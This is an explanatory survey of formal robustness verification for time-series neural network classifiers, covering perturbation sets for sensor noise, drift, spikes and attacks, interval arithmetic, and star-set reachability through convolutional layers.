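# Formal robustness verification of neural networks for time-series classification in safety-critical applications

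## Time-series classifiers and what a robustness proof states

Formal robustness verification of a time-series classifier is the attempt to prove mathematically that a neural network keeps assigning a recording to the same class when the recording is slightly disturbed. The recordings come from sensors such as chest electrodes, microphones, or temperature probes in an engine. Sensors drift, pick up noise and lose readings, and even a well-trained network can change its classification after an alteration that a person would hardly notice, so a good score on test data is not much reassurance where a misclassification is costly or dangerous.

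At CERN, a neural network helps operators align bent crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam of the Large Hadron Collider. The network reads two radiation monitors while a crystal rotates and classifies each stretch of signal as "no channeling", "partial well" or "channeling". Only "channeling" indicates a good orientation, and a false report of it can make operators stop the scan too early. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how often plausible noise can change the class. Satellites turn themselves with reaction wheels, which are motor-driven discs that nobody can repair in orbit. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, tried to prove that networks looking for early signs of wheel failure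 give stable answers.

### From a recording to a class

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements of one or more features. With $n$ features and $T$ time steps, it forms an $n \times T$ matrix $x$, whose column $x_t$ contains the measurements from step $t$. The CERN network takes two features, one per monitor, over 630 time steps. Changing the order of the columns produces a different time series, even though the values are the same.

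A classifier turns this matrix into scores $s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x)$, one for each of $K$ classes, and picks the class with the largest score. Most networks then apply softmax, a function that converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so that users can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so Pal and Johnson (2023) leave it out and verify the raw scores in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*.

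A regression network returns a number instead of a class. Mohammadi Foumani, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression*, reserve the term "extrinsic regression" for predicting a quantity outside the series rather than forecasting its next values. Several of the main verification experiments on time series are of this kind. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, worked on networks that estimate the charge of a battery and the remaining life of a turbine engine. Such a network counts as robust at a time step if all its possible outputs lie between two fixed limits, whereas the check for a classifier compares its outputs with each other, and these usually change together.

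### How three kinds of network use earlier measurements

A one-dimensional convolutional network slides a short filter along the time axis. For one feature and a filter of length three, the output at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \max(0,\; w_1 x_{t-1} + w_2 x_t + w_3 x_{t+1} + b).$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called ReLU, and the weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and the constant $b$ are the same at every step. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which all three weights equal one third and the filter computes a moving average. Training finds weights that respond to more useful shapes. Each output of one such layer depends on three time steps, a second layer extends this to five, and each further layer adds two more. The CERN network has two convolutional layers and then averages each of its 160 output channels over all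 630 steps, so every part of the recording can influence the result. Neighbouring outputs $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ share two of their three measurements, so one bad reading shifts several outputs at once in related ways. A verifier that does not track this relation will consider combinations of outputs that cannot happen.

A simple recurrent network reads one column at a time and passes a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

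$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

$W$ and $U$ are weight matrices, and $\tanh$ maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. Pal (2024), in *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, writes the same equation with a general activation function, such as tanh or ReLU. If the class scores come from the last hidden state, the first measurement reaches them only through $T-1$ further updates, all with the same $W$. Over long recordings, the training signal tends to vanish or explode as it passes back through these updates. Mohammadi Foumani and colleagues list this among the reasons few people build classifiers this way.

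The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, to carry information over longer stretches:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g_t$ is the candidate new content at step $t$. The network computes the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, from the current measurement and the previous hidden state. It keeps old content almost unchanged where $f_t$ is close to 1 and discards it where $f_t$ is close to 0. A further gate controls how much of the cell state enters the hidden state. Because the gates depend on the recording, a disturbance can change both the content an LSTM stores and whether it keeps that content.

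Most new classifiers no longer belong to the recurrent and convolutional families, which include the networks that Pal and Johnson set out to verify. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) screened peer-reviewed papers that used a standard archive of multi-feature recordings and found 54 new classifiers proposed in 2025. One was recurrent and seven were convolutional, together about a seventh of the total. Sixteen were transformers, which relate all time steps to each other directly, and twelve were foundation models, meant as a common base for many tasks. Each hybrid received a single label, so the count probably misses some recurrent components.

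### Local robustness

Take a recording $x$ that the network assigns to class $k$. The perturbation set $P(x)$ is the set of all disturbed versions of $x$ that a proof must cover, for example every matrix whose entries each lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the entries of $x$. The network is locally robust at $x$ if

$$s_k(x') > s_j(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \in P(x) \text{ and every class } j \neq k.$$

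Longuet and colleagues checked statements of this form with Marabou, a tool that searches for solutions to systems of constraints. Their networks choose among four classes, so each check takes three queries, one for each rival class $j$. In each query, Marabou searches for an input in the set that the network assigns to class $j$. If none of the three queries has a solution, the property holds. A solution to any of them is a counterexample, an input that changes the class.

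The formula does not include the true class, so a network can be locally robust at a recording that it misclassifies, and even a network that gives every recording the same class is robust everywhere. For this reason, Longuet and colleagues checked robustness only on recordings that the algorithm had classified correctly.

### Reachable sets and interval arithmetic

A perturbation set usually has infinitely many members, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Many verifiers compute with whole sets instead. The reachable set of a layer, a hidden state or an output is the set of all values it can take for inputs in $P(x)$. If every point in the output's reachable set has $s_k$ as its largest score, the network is robust at $x$.

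Exact reachable sets can become very complicated, since each ReLU may split a set into pieces. An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains the reachable set and possibly values that cannot occur. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the example of four points, (1,0), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,1). The smallest box around them, $[0,2] \times [0,2]$, also contains (0,0) and (2,2), which are not in the original set. If the whole box lies outside the region where the class would change, so do the four points. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) uses this reasoning to justify a superset in a safety proof. If the box does touch that region, the contact may come from a point like (0,0) that never occurs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) therefore concludes that a failed proof by over-approximation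 does not settle whether the property holds.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute such boxes. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each quantity and combines them by fixed rules:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

Multiplying an interval by a positive weight scales both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. For an increasing function such as ReLU or tanh, applying the function to each end gives the new ends. Each rule produces an interval that contains every possible result, so the final box contains the reachable set; *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) includes this as a theorem. The method takes little compute, but it doesn't track which quantities depend on the same measurement. If $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, the subtraction rule gives $x - x$ the range $[-2,2]$, although the answer is always 0.

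Classifiers meet the same problem in their last step. Pal and Johnson count a recording as robust if the lower bound of the right class's score is at least as high as the upper bounds of all the other scores. Apart from ties, this is sufficient, because no rival can then overtake the right class. But it is not necessary. Suppose one measurement is uncertain by an amount $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, and the two class scores are

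$$s_A = 3 + 2\alpha, \qquad s_B = 2 + 2\alpha.$$

The score of A ranges from 1 to 5 and the score of B from 0 to 4. The ranges overlap, so the test fails. Yet $s_A - s_B = 1$ for every value of $\alpha$, so the class never changes. The test compares A's score at $\alpha=-1$ with B's score at $\alpha=+1$, but no single recording produces both. The bounds on the separate scores are already exact, so they cannot be tightened to fix this.

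The verifier can avoid this problem by bounding the difference between scores directly. For each rival class $j$, it finds the minimum of $s_k - s_j$ over the perturbation set, and the network is robust if every minimum is positive. When the minima are exact, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The method needs a set representation that keeps both scores in terms of the same $\alpha$, such as star sets, which describe all quantities through shared variables.

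### Three verdicts

A verifier can return "robust", "not robust" (ideally with a counterexample) or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports "robust" for an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "robust" or "not robust". Over-approximation gives soundness without completeness. Pal applies the same distinction to computed output sets. Such a set is sound if it contains every output that can occur, and complete if it also contains nothing else.

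Complete verification takes a lot of computation because the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Small networks are still manageable. The networks in the satellite study have one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, and each query has 13 constraints over 60 variables. Marabou solved every query.

Soundness also holds only for the set of inputs given to the verifier. The satellite networks do not read the raw time series. Earlier software condenses each recording into a histogram of changes in friction, and no tool known to the team could compute all the histograms that a disturbed recording might yield. Longuet and colleagues therefore disturbed each recording ten times, drew an envelope around the ten resulting histograms, and used Marabou to check everything inside it. They state that this envelope is neither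 an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, so it may miss some possible histograms and include others that no disturbed recording would produce. Going from ten to a hundred repetitions widened the envelope by only about 2%, which suggests that ten repetitions capture most of the spread. Because the envelope still comes from sampling, the proof applies to the envelope and not to the sensor noise itself.

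### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An ordinary test runs the network on some disturbed recordings and checks whether the class changes. An adversarial attack guides the search for such a change, typically by following the gradient of the scores towards the nearest rival class. A single counterexample from either method refutes local robustness, but if neither finds one, the rest of the perturbation set remains unexamined.

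The CERN results show that attacks can miss counterexamples. The network's accuracy was 0.939 on 296 undisturbed test windows, which are stretches of signal cut from the scans. Fink and colleagues then allowed disturbances of up to 12% of each channel's standard deviation and ran the same kind of attack, with the same settings, from two software libraries. The share of windows that withstood the attack was 0.794 with Foolbox and 0.838 with ART, or 235 and 248 windows. Foolbox therefore found counterexamples for at least 13 windows that had withstood ART's attack. It may have missed others, so the researchers call such figures optimistic upper bounds. They relied on attacks partly because the deployed system rescales every window by its own mean and standard deviation, an operation that verifiers can handle only with specially built bounds.

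### Percentage robustness

Verification papers usually sum up their results as percentage robustness (PR), the share of tested recordings or time steps for which robustness was proved:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N_{\text{robust}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100.$$

The denominator of PR varies between studies. For audio classifiers, Pal and Johnson count whole recordings, and in their experiment on spoken vowels they count only the correctly classified ones. In the regression work on batteries and engines, Pal and colleagues count time steps within one signal, so the two percentages are not comparable. A recording with the verdict "unknown" lowers PR just as a recording with a counterexample does, so PR from a sound verifier is a lower bound on the share of tested recordings that are robust. The share that withstands an attack is an upper bound.

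PR measures how often local robustness could be proved on a particular list of recordings, but both of these papers also describe it as a measure of "global robustness". In the strict sense, which Pal defines, global robustness requires the property to hold at every possible input. No classifier that uses more than one class can meet that requirement over the whole input space. If a recording of one class is gradually changed into a recording of another, in steps smaller than the permitted disturbance, the class must change at some step, and the property fails there.

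PR gives no guarantee for a recording outside that list. It can support a statistical estimate if the tested recordings are a random sample of those the network will be used on, but the estimate is less precise than a figure of 100% suggests. If 3% of all recordings were not robust, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. With a new sensor or a different patient population, the estimate is no longer justified.

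A proof can cover untested inputs if it applies to a region defined by general conditions instead of the neighbourhood of one recording. Longuet and colleagues proved that every histogram inside a certain envelope, and with a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83, is classified as the mildest level of one wheel anomaly, including histograms that no satellite has yet produced. The conditions exclude 30 of the recorded histograms for that class, about 11%. The team found no conditions that worked for the middle level of the same anomaly or for any class of a second anomaly.

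## Sensor noise, faults and attacks written as sets of inputs

A robustness proof covers only the disturbances in its perturbation set, so an engineer has to decide beforehand which sensor errors to expect and how large they can get. Experiments since 2019 show which kinds of error change a classifier's answer and how easily.

### How little it takes to change the class

An early broad test came from Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They trained a deep convolutional network on each of the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a standard collection of one-feature series, and altered the test recordings in a single step:

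$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)).$$

$J$ is the loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the class it first reported. The attack moves every measurement by exactly $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This cut the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average. A slower attack, which takes many smaller steps while staying within $\varepsilon$ of the original, cut accuracy by 56.89%. On a dataset of ham samples, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%.

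Attacks of this kind leave square-wave steps in a heart trace, which no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues avoided these steps in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020) by averaging the disturbance over neighbouring time steps. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 challenge on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from a single pair of electrodes. The network's accuracy on undisturbed recordings was 0.88. The smooth attack changed its classification of 74% of the test recordings that it had classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered tracings and judged that both tracings belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 pairs.

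In *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion*, Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) simulated ordinary hardware failures in wearable activity sensors, whereas both previous experiments searched for harmful inputs. One of their datasets has 113 channels from 19 body-worn units and covers 17 activities. They scored each network by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. An LSTM scored 80.7 out of 100 on complete data, 79.3 when 30% of the readings were missing at scattered points, and 73.9 when whole measurement axes failed. Fan and colleagues trained every network on the same simulated failures, which probably reduced these losses. Their own network lost 2.0 points on average with such training and 4.6 without it.

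Losing 30% of the data is a large disturbance. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) tested a disturbance closer in size to what a verifier would consider, adding random noise of 5% of each feature's standard deviation to 23 datasets. The networks tested were encoders, which turn a recording into a vector for a simple classifier to use. With five labelled examples per class, one encoder lost 3.18 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 0.07. Three datasets accounted for 85% of the additional relative loss, so the harm from small random noise depends heavily on the task and the network.

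### Noise, faults and attacks

*Measurement noise* is a small random error in every reading. In a heart recording, involuntary muscle contractions add high-frequency noise (*Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, 2025).

A *constant offset* shifts all readings of one sensor by the same amount. An accelerometer on the arm measures gravity as well as movement, and the share of gravity on each axis depends on how the device is positioned that day. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) reports that rescaling each short window by its own mean and standard deviation cancelled this shift between sessions and raised validation performance by half a percentage point.

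With *slow drift*, the error grows or wanders over time. For example, breathing and body movement make the baseline of a heart trace rise and fall. For the satellite reaction wheels, domain experts asked Longuet and colleagues to include a straight-line trend to represent a gradually degrading sensor.

A *spike* is a large error at a single time step. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) inserts spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations into wind turbine telemetry and other data. The paper tests forecasting networks, but the simulated faults would be the same for a classifier. It also simulates stuck sensors, which repeat the last valid reading, and timing faults, which move measurements to other time steps and need a different form of input set.

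*Dropped samples* occur when a radio link fails or a battery runs flat. The software has to fill the gap, often with a zero, but after normalisation zero is also an ordinary reading. Fan and colleagues therefore gave their network a second input that marks which readings are real. Without it, the network's score fell by 8.4 points when all sensors of one type on a body-worn unit failed.

In a *deliberate attack*, a person chooses the error. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered the spectrum of a Robusta coffee sample to make their network classify it as the more expensive Arabica. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) trained a substitute network using only the class labels that the target reported, and developed their attack on the substitute. Access to the signal is harder to get. *Deep learning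 electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reported that the researchers behind the heart study thought a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on a real device. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that injects altered heartbeats into the sensor readings, so an attacker with physical access has at least one way to change the signal.

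### Worst cases and ordinary errors

A worst-case proof treats every member of the perturbation set alike, however improbable it is. This suits deliberate attacks, since an attacker looks for the one combination of errors that does the most damage. Random errors behave quite differently. Take a score that is the plain sum of 30 readings from one sensor, each wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker can shift the sum by $30\varepsilon$. Independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of their sum is

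$$\varepsilon\sqrt{30/3} \approx 3.2\,\varepsilon.$$

The attacker's result is more than nine standard deviations from the mean, so noise will almost never produce it. This distance grows with the square root of the number of readings. That is consistent with what Ismail Fawaz and colleagues observed, that short series were harder to attack. A dataset with only 24 time steps was the second hardest of their 85.

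Classifiers also tend to do well in tests with random noise. In *DeepArrhythmia* (2026), a heartbeat classifier's performance barely changed until the noise was more than a quarter as large as the signal. A filter in front of the network removed nearly all baseline drift. A verifier might well fail to prove such a classifier robust even though it works in the clinic.

Worst-case analysis is still useful for sensors. Faults do not cancel out as noise does. If the sensor in the example reads $\varepsilon$ too high throughout, the sum shifts by the full $30\varepsilon$, even without an attacker. Harmful inputs can also be common. Han and colleagues took one of their altered tracings, added small random noise, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified all 1,000. They started from a successful attack, so the test does not show how often noise alone would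 cause a misclassification. But they point out that consumer devices may soon run millions of heart tests a week, and at that scale even rare errors happen. A worst-case proof also needs no assumption about how errors are distributed, which engineers often do not know.

There is some evidence that the two kinds of robustness overlap. Windmann and colleagues found that training forecasting networks on worst-case inputs was one of the two best defences where errors in the recorded values caused most of the damage. On road-traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did more harm, training on simulated faults worked better.

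When the concern is an attacker, it makes sense to let the error in each reading vary independently up to a fixed size. A proof of robustness for this set also covers every sensor error up to that size. If the proof fails, the cause may be a zigzag that no sensor would produce, and a smaller set containing only errors shaped like the expected fault gives a more useful answer. For independent random noise, an engineer would usually rather know the probability of misclassification.

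A limit on the size of each error is a rough model even for attacks. An attacker who controls the signal could replace it altogether, and the limit represents the attacker's wish to go unnoticed. Whether people notice an attack also depends on its shape. In the heart study, clinicians could tell square-wave attacks from the original signals 95% of the time, but smooth attacks only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

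### The L-infinity box and four noise patterns

The $L_\infty$ norm of a disturbance is its largest single error:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty = \max_{i,t}\, |x'_{i,t} - x_{i,t}|,$$

where $i$ is the feature and $t$ the time step. The $L_\infty$ box contains every $x'$ for which this is at most $\varepsilon$. Temperatures and pressures have different units, so in practice each feature needs its own bound $\varepsilon_i$. An equivalent way to write the box is

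$$x'_{i,t} = x_{i,t} + \alpha_{i,t}, \qquad -\varepsilon_i \le \alpha_{i,t} \le \varepsilon_i.$$

Each $\alpha_{i,t}$ is a free variable, and in a star set it becomes a predicate variable. Pal and colleagues define four patterns, which differ in which readings get their own variable. The last column gives the number of variables for their engine data, which has 17 features and 30 time steps.

| Pattern | Readings that can change | Variables, $n$ features and $T$ steps | Variables, 17 features and 30 steps |
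|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, single instance (SFSI) | one feature at one step | $1$ | 1 |
| Single feature, all instances (SFAI) | one feature at every step | $T$ | 30 |
| Multifeature, single instance (MFSI) | every feature at one step | $n$ | 17 |
| Multifeature, all instances (MFAI) | every feature at every step | $nT$ | 510 |

With equal bounds, the last set, MFAI, contains the other three, so a proof for it covers them too. MFAI is also by far the hardest to verify. A box with 510 variables has $2^{510}$ corners, a 154-digit number, which is too many to test individually.

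Pal and colleagues applied these patterns to their regression networks for batteries and engines. In the single-instance patterns they disturbed only the last of the 30 steps, so those proofs do not cover an error at step 12. They left out MFAI for the engine because the computation was too heavy and because they thought noise in an industrial plant was unlikely to affect all features over a long period. The second reason is reasonable for faults, since seventeen sensors seldom fail together. But ordinary measurement noise is present in every sensor at every step, and MFAI is the only one of the four patterns that describes it.

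### Offset, drift, spikes and gaps as sets

A constant offset of feature $i$ needs one variable, however long the recording is:

$$x'_{i,t} = x_{i,t} + \alpha \quad \text{for all } t, \qquad |\alpha| \le c.$$

For a linear drift that starts at zero and reaches $\alpha$ at the last step, the set is

$$x'_{i,t} = x_{i,t} + \alpha\,\frac{t-1}{T-1}, \qquad |\alpha| \le d.$$

A change of amplitude, $x'_{i,t} = (1+\alpha)\,x_{i,t}$, also takes one variable, $\alpha$. Each of these sets is a line segment in the space of all recordings. The SFAI box with a bound of $c$ contains the whole offset segment, but also many recordings in which the error varies from step to step.

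If a convolutional filter computes the difference between neighbouring readings, $x_{t+1} - x_t$, an offset leaves its output unchanged. A drift of up to $\varepsilon$ over 30 steps changes the difference by at most $\varepsilon/29$, or about $0.03\,\varepsilon$. In the SFAI box, one reading can rise by $\varepsilon$ while its neighbour falls by $\varepsilon$, which changes the difference by $2\varepsilon$, 58 times as much. A classifier that relies on such differences may therefore be provably robust to drift but not provably robust over a box of the same size.

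The sets can be added together. A sensor with an offset, a drift and some residual noise gives

$$x'_{i,t} = x_{i,t} + \alpha + \beta\,\frac{t-1}{T-1} + r_t, \qquad |\alpha| \le c,\quad |\beta| \le d,\quad |r_t| \le \rho.$$

Over 30 steps this takes 32 variables, two more than the plain box for that feature. But if $\rho$ is small, neighbouring readings can move only slightly apart, so the set is much smaller than a box wide enough to cover the total error. Interval arithmetic would lose this advantage immediately, whereas a star set can keep $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as shared variables.

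The smooth attacks on electrocardiograms fit the same scheme. Han and colleagues took a disturbance $\theta$ with bounded entries and replaced each entry with a weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging is linear, so the altered tracing has the form $x + M\theta$ for a fixed matrix $M$. The weights in each average are positive and sum to one, so the altered tracing stays inside the $L_\infty$ box. A proof over the box would therefore cover all of these attacks. A proof over the smaller set $x + M\theta$ would also cover them, without having to cover the square waves that a cardiologist would spot.

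Spikes are different because their timing is unknown. One spike in a 17-by-30 recording can make any one of the 510 readings wrong, possibly by a lot. The set is a union of 510 line segments, which a verifier can check one at a time, each with a single variable. With two spikes, there are 129,795 pairs of positions to check. A single MFAI box as wide as the spike would cover every case in one run, but it also allows all 510 readings to be wrong by that much at once, and hardly any classifier would pass.

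If the software always fills missing readings with zero, a given gap produces one particular input, which can be checked by running the network on it. A single unbroken gap in 30 time steps has 465 possible combinations of position and length. Scattered losses are harder to enumerate because any subset of the readings could be missing. The verifier can instead let each reading take any value between its true value and zero. This covers every pattern of losses, but also many inputs with partly reduced readings, which never occur.

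Any preprocessing changes these sets. Subtracting each feature's mean over the window removes a constant offset, and dividing by its standard deviation also removes scaling by a positive factor. A proof that starts from the normalised data should therefore leave those faults out. For other faults, the division is a problem because it makes the normalised readings depend nonlinearly on the variables that describe the fault.

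### How large to make the set

Pal and colleagues set their bounds as a percentage of the mean. For the battery, they used 1, 2.5, 5 and 10%. For the engine, they report 0.1, 0.5 and 1% in the text but 1, 2.5 and 5% in the results table.

A bound set as a percentage of a sensor's mean reading depends on where the scale has its zero. If a thermometer's average reading is 20 °C, one percent of the mean is 0.2 degrees. In kelvin the same average is 293, and one percent is 2.9 degrees, nearly fifteen times as much. The problem can also arise without a change of units. Battery current is positive in one direction and negative in the other, so its mean can be close to zero even when the sensor's error is not.

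Normalisation makes this worse. The 17 engine features went through z-scoring, which replaces each reading $x$ by

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Over those data the mean of $z$ is zero, and any percentage of zero is zero. The perturbation set then contains only the original recording, and a classifier passes automatically. The mean over one recording is usually a little off zero, but this hardly helps. An engine whose feature averages 2 would get twenty times as much noise as one whose feature averages 0.1, though both have the same sensor. Pal and colleagues do not specify whether they took the mean before or after normalisation, so their engine percentages do not translate into a sensor error.

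A sensor's data sheet is a better basis for the bound than a percentage of the mean. If it guarantees an error of at most $e$ in physical units, the bound after z-scoring is $e/\sigma$, regardless of where the scale's zero is. The battery study gives an accuracy only for its laboratory tester, which is rated at 75 amperes and 5 volts. The accuracy is printed as "0.1 of full scale", which presumably means 0.1%, or 0.005 volts and 0.075 amperes. For a cell at about 3.6 volts, 1% of the mean is 0.036 volts, about seven times the tester's error. For an average current of 1 ampere, 1% is 0.01 amperes, less than a seventh of the tester's error. A 1% bound is therefore too loose for voltage and too tight for current. A car's own sensors would have different error limits.

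Data sheets describe a healthy instrument, so they give no bound for a loose electrode or a worn bearing. Pal and colleagues mention that sensor makers sometimes do not know where noise comes from. Another common bound is a fraction of each feature's standard deviation, such as the 12% in the CERN study. It does not depend on the feature's zero point or units, but it scales with how much the process varies, so it can be too small when a steady process has a poor sensor. Windmann and colleagues chose standard severities for comparing networks, such as a drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, and advise calibrating these to the faults on record for a particular system.

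Field measurements of noise usually come as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{mean square of the signal}}{\text{mean square of the error}}.$$

*Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) cites earlier literature for an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 decibels in heart recordings with muscle noise, which means the noise is about 0.32 times as large as the signal. This is a typical size, but a box is defined by a maximum, and Gaussian noise has no maximum. To contain all the errors in 510 independent Gaussian readings with a probability of 95%, the box must extend 3.9 standard deviations each way, which here is about 1.2 times the typical size of the signal. Such a box would include tracings in which the small waves between the main beats have vanished, and a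 doctor might rightly give those a different diagnosis. A box is therefore unsuitable for strong noise, because no accurate classifier could be robust over all of it.

Longuet and colleagues raised the strength of each disturbance step by step from 0.001 to find the largest at which the class stayed stable, rather than fixing one bound in advance. Removing up to half of the readings made little difference for most classes, but scaling the amplitude by more than 2% strongly affected the result. Most of the class changes were between urgency levels of the same anomaly, and the networks were much more stable when the only question was whether an anomaly was present. An engineer can compare a limit like that 2% with the sensor's known gain error to decide whether the margin is wide enough.

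## Star sets through convolutions over time

The offset, drift and noise sets described so far all take the form of a recording plus fixed patterns, each multiplied by a bounded variable. A star set keeps this form as a verifier propagates it through a network, so errors with a common cause still vary together at the output.

### The star set

A star set consists of a centre $c$, basis vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and linear constraints on their weights. It contains every point

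$$x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i v_i \quad \text{with} \quad C\alpha \le d.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are the predicate variables, and each row of $C$ and $d$ is one inequality. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) shows how to propagate these sets through ReLU networks, and notes that a star set can represent any bounded convex polyhedron, a region with flat faces and no dents. For a time series, the centre and the basis vectors are $n \times T$ matrices. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for arrays of any shape, including video. Most of the experiments below used NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University.

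Suppose a sensor with an error of at most 0.1 records four readings: 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.2. These form the centre. A constant offset needs one basis vector, $(1,1,1,1)$, with $-0.1 \le \alpha \le 0.1$. Independent noise needs four, from $(1,0,0,0)$ to $(0,0,0,1)$, each with its own variable. The constraints can also link variables. Adding

$$-0.01 \le \alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1} \le 0.01$$

to the noise set describes an error that can be as large as 0.1 but changes by at most 0.01 from one reading to the next. No box can express that.

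### Affine layers and convolutions

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector $b$. For any point of a star set, this gives

$$W\Big(c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Big) + b = (Wc + b) + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W v_i).$$

The result is another star set, with centre $Wc + b$, basis vectors $Wv_i$ and the same constraints on $\alpha$. The constant $b$ is added only to the centre, because in a basis vector it would be multiplied by $\alpha_i$. This step is exact. Each permitted $\alpha$ gives one input and the layer's output for that input, so the new set contains every possible output and nothing else.

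A one-dimensional convolution is also affine, since each output is a weighted sum of a few neighbouring readings plus a constant. The verifier runs the layer on the centre, then applies the same filter, without its constant, along each basis vector. For example, if the filter computes $w_1 x_{t-1} + w_2 x_t + w_3 x_{t+1}$, a basis vector with a single 1 at step 5 becomes one with $w_3$ at step 4, $w_2$ at step 5 and $w_1$ at step 6. One predicate variable then appears in three outputs, with the correct weight in each. Pal and colleagues state this as a lemma for convolutions along the time axis, and it is exact because the convolution is affine. Averaging over time is also affine, as is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by fixed constants in a trained network.

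### An offset and independent noise

The earlier difference filter, $y_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, shows how shared variables work in a star set. On the four readings above it gives 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. With independent noise, the output is

$$y_t = (c_t - c_{t-1}) + \alpha_t - \alpha_{t-1}.$$

The error reaches 0.2 when one reading is 0.1 too high and the one before it is 0.1 too low. With a constant offset of up to 0.1, both readings contain the same variable:

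$$y_t = (c_t + \alpha) - (c_{t-1} + \alpha) = c_t - c_{t-1}.$$

The error is zero because the filter turns the star set's basis vector $(1,1,1,1)$ into $(0,0,0)$, which removes $\alpha$ from the output. For the slowly changing noise, the linking constraint limits the error to 0.01.

Interval arithmetic starts from the same bounds in all three cases. The first reading lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and the second between 2.0 and 2.2, so their difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3. This gives an error of ±0.2, whether the disturbance is noise or an offset that cannot affect the output.

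For a single output under independent noise, the interval is correct, but it becomes too wide one layer later. If the next layer adds up all 29 differences in a 30-step recording, every reading except the first and last cancels, which leaves $x_{30} - x_1$ with an error of at most 0.2. The star set gives this bound because each of the variables $\alpha_2$ to $\alpha_{29}$ occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Interval arithmetic adds 29 errors of 0.2 and gives a bound of 5.8.

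Convolutional layers often add zeros before the first reading to keep the output as long as the input. The first output of a difference filter is then $y_1 = x_1 - 0$, which contains the whole offset. A network whose filters compute only differences may therefore still react slightly to an offset, and the star set includes this effect.

### Exact splitting at a ReLU

ReLU is not affine, but it acts as an affine map on a neuron whose sign is the same over the whole star set. The verifier leaves the neuron unchanged if it is always positive, and sets its entry to zero in the centre and every basis vector if it is always negative. It determines the sign by computing the neuron's minimum and maximum with linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

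If the range contains both signs, the exact method splits the star set in two. In the noise example, the second reading minus the first is

$$y_2 = 0.1 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_1,$$

which lies between −0.1 and 0.3. One of the new stars has the extra constraint $0.1 + \alpha_2 - \alpha_1 \ge 0$ and keeps $y_2$ as it is. The other has the opposite constraint, and its entry for this neuron becomes zero. Together the two stars contain exactly the outputs that can occur. Under a constant offset, $y_2$ is always 0.1 and no split is necessary, so shared variables can save work as well as tighten bounds.

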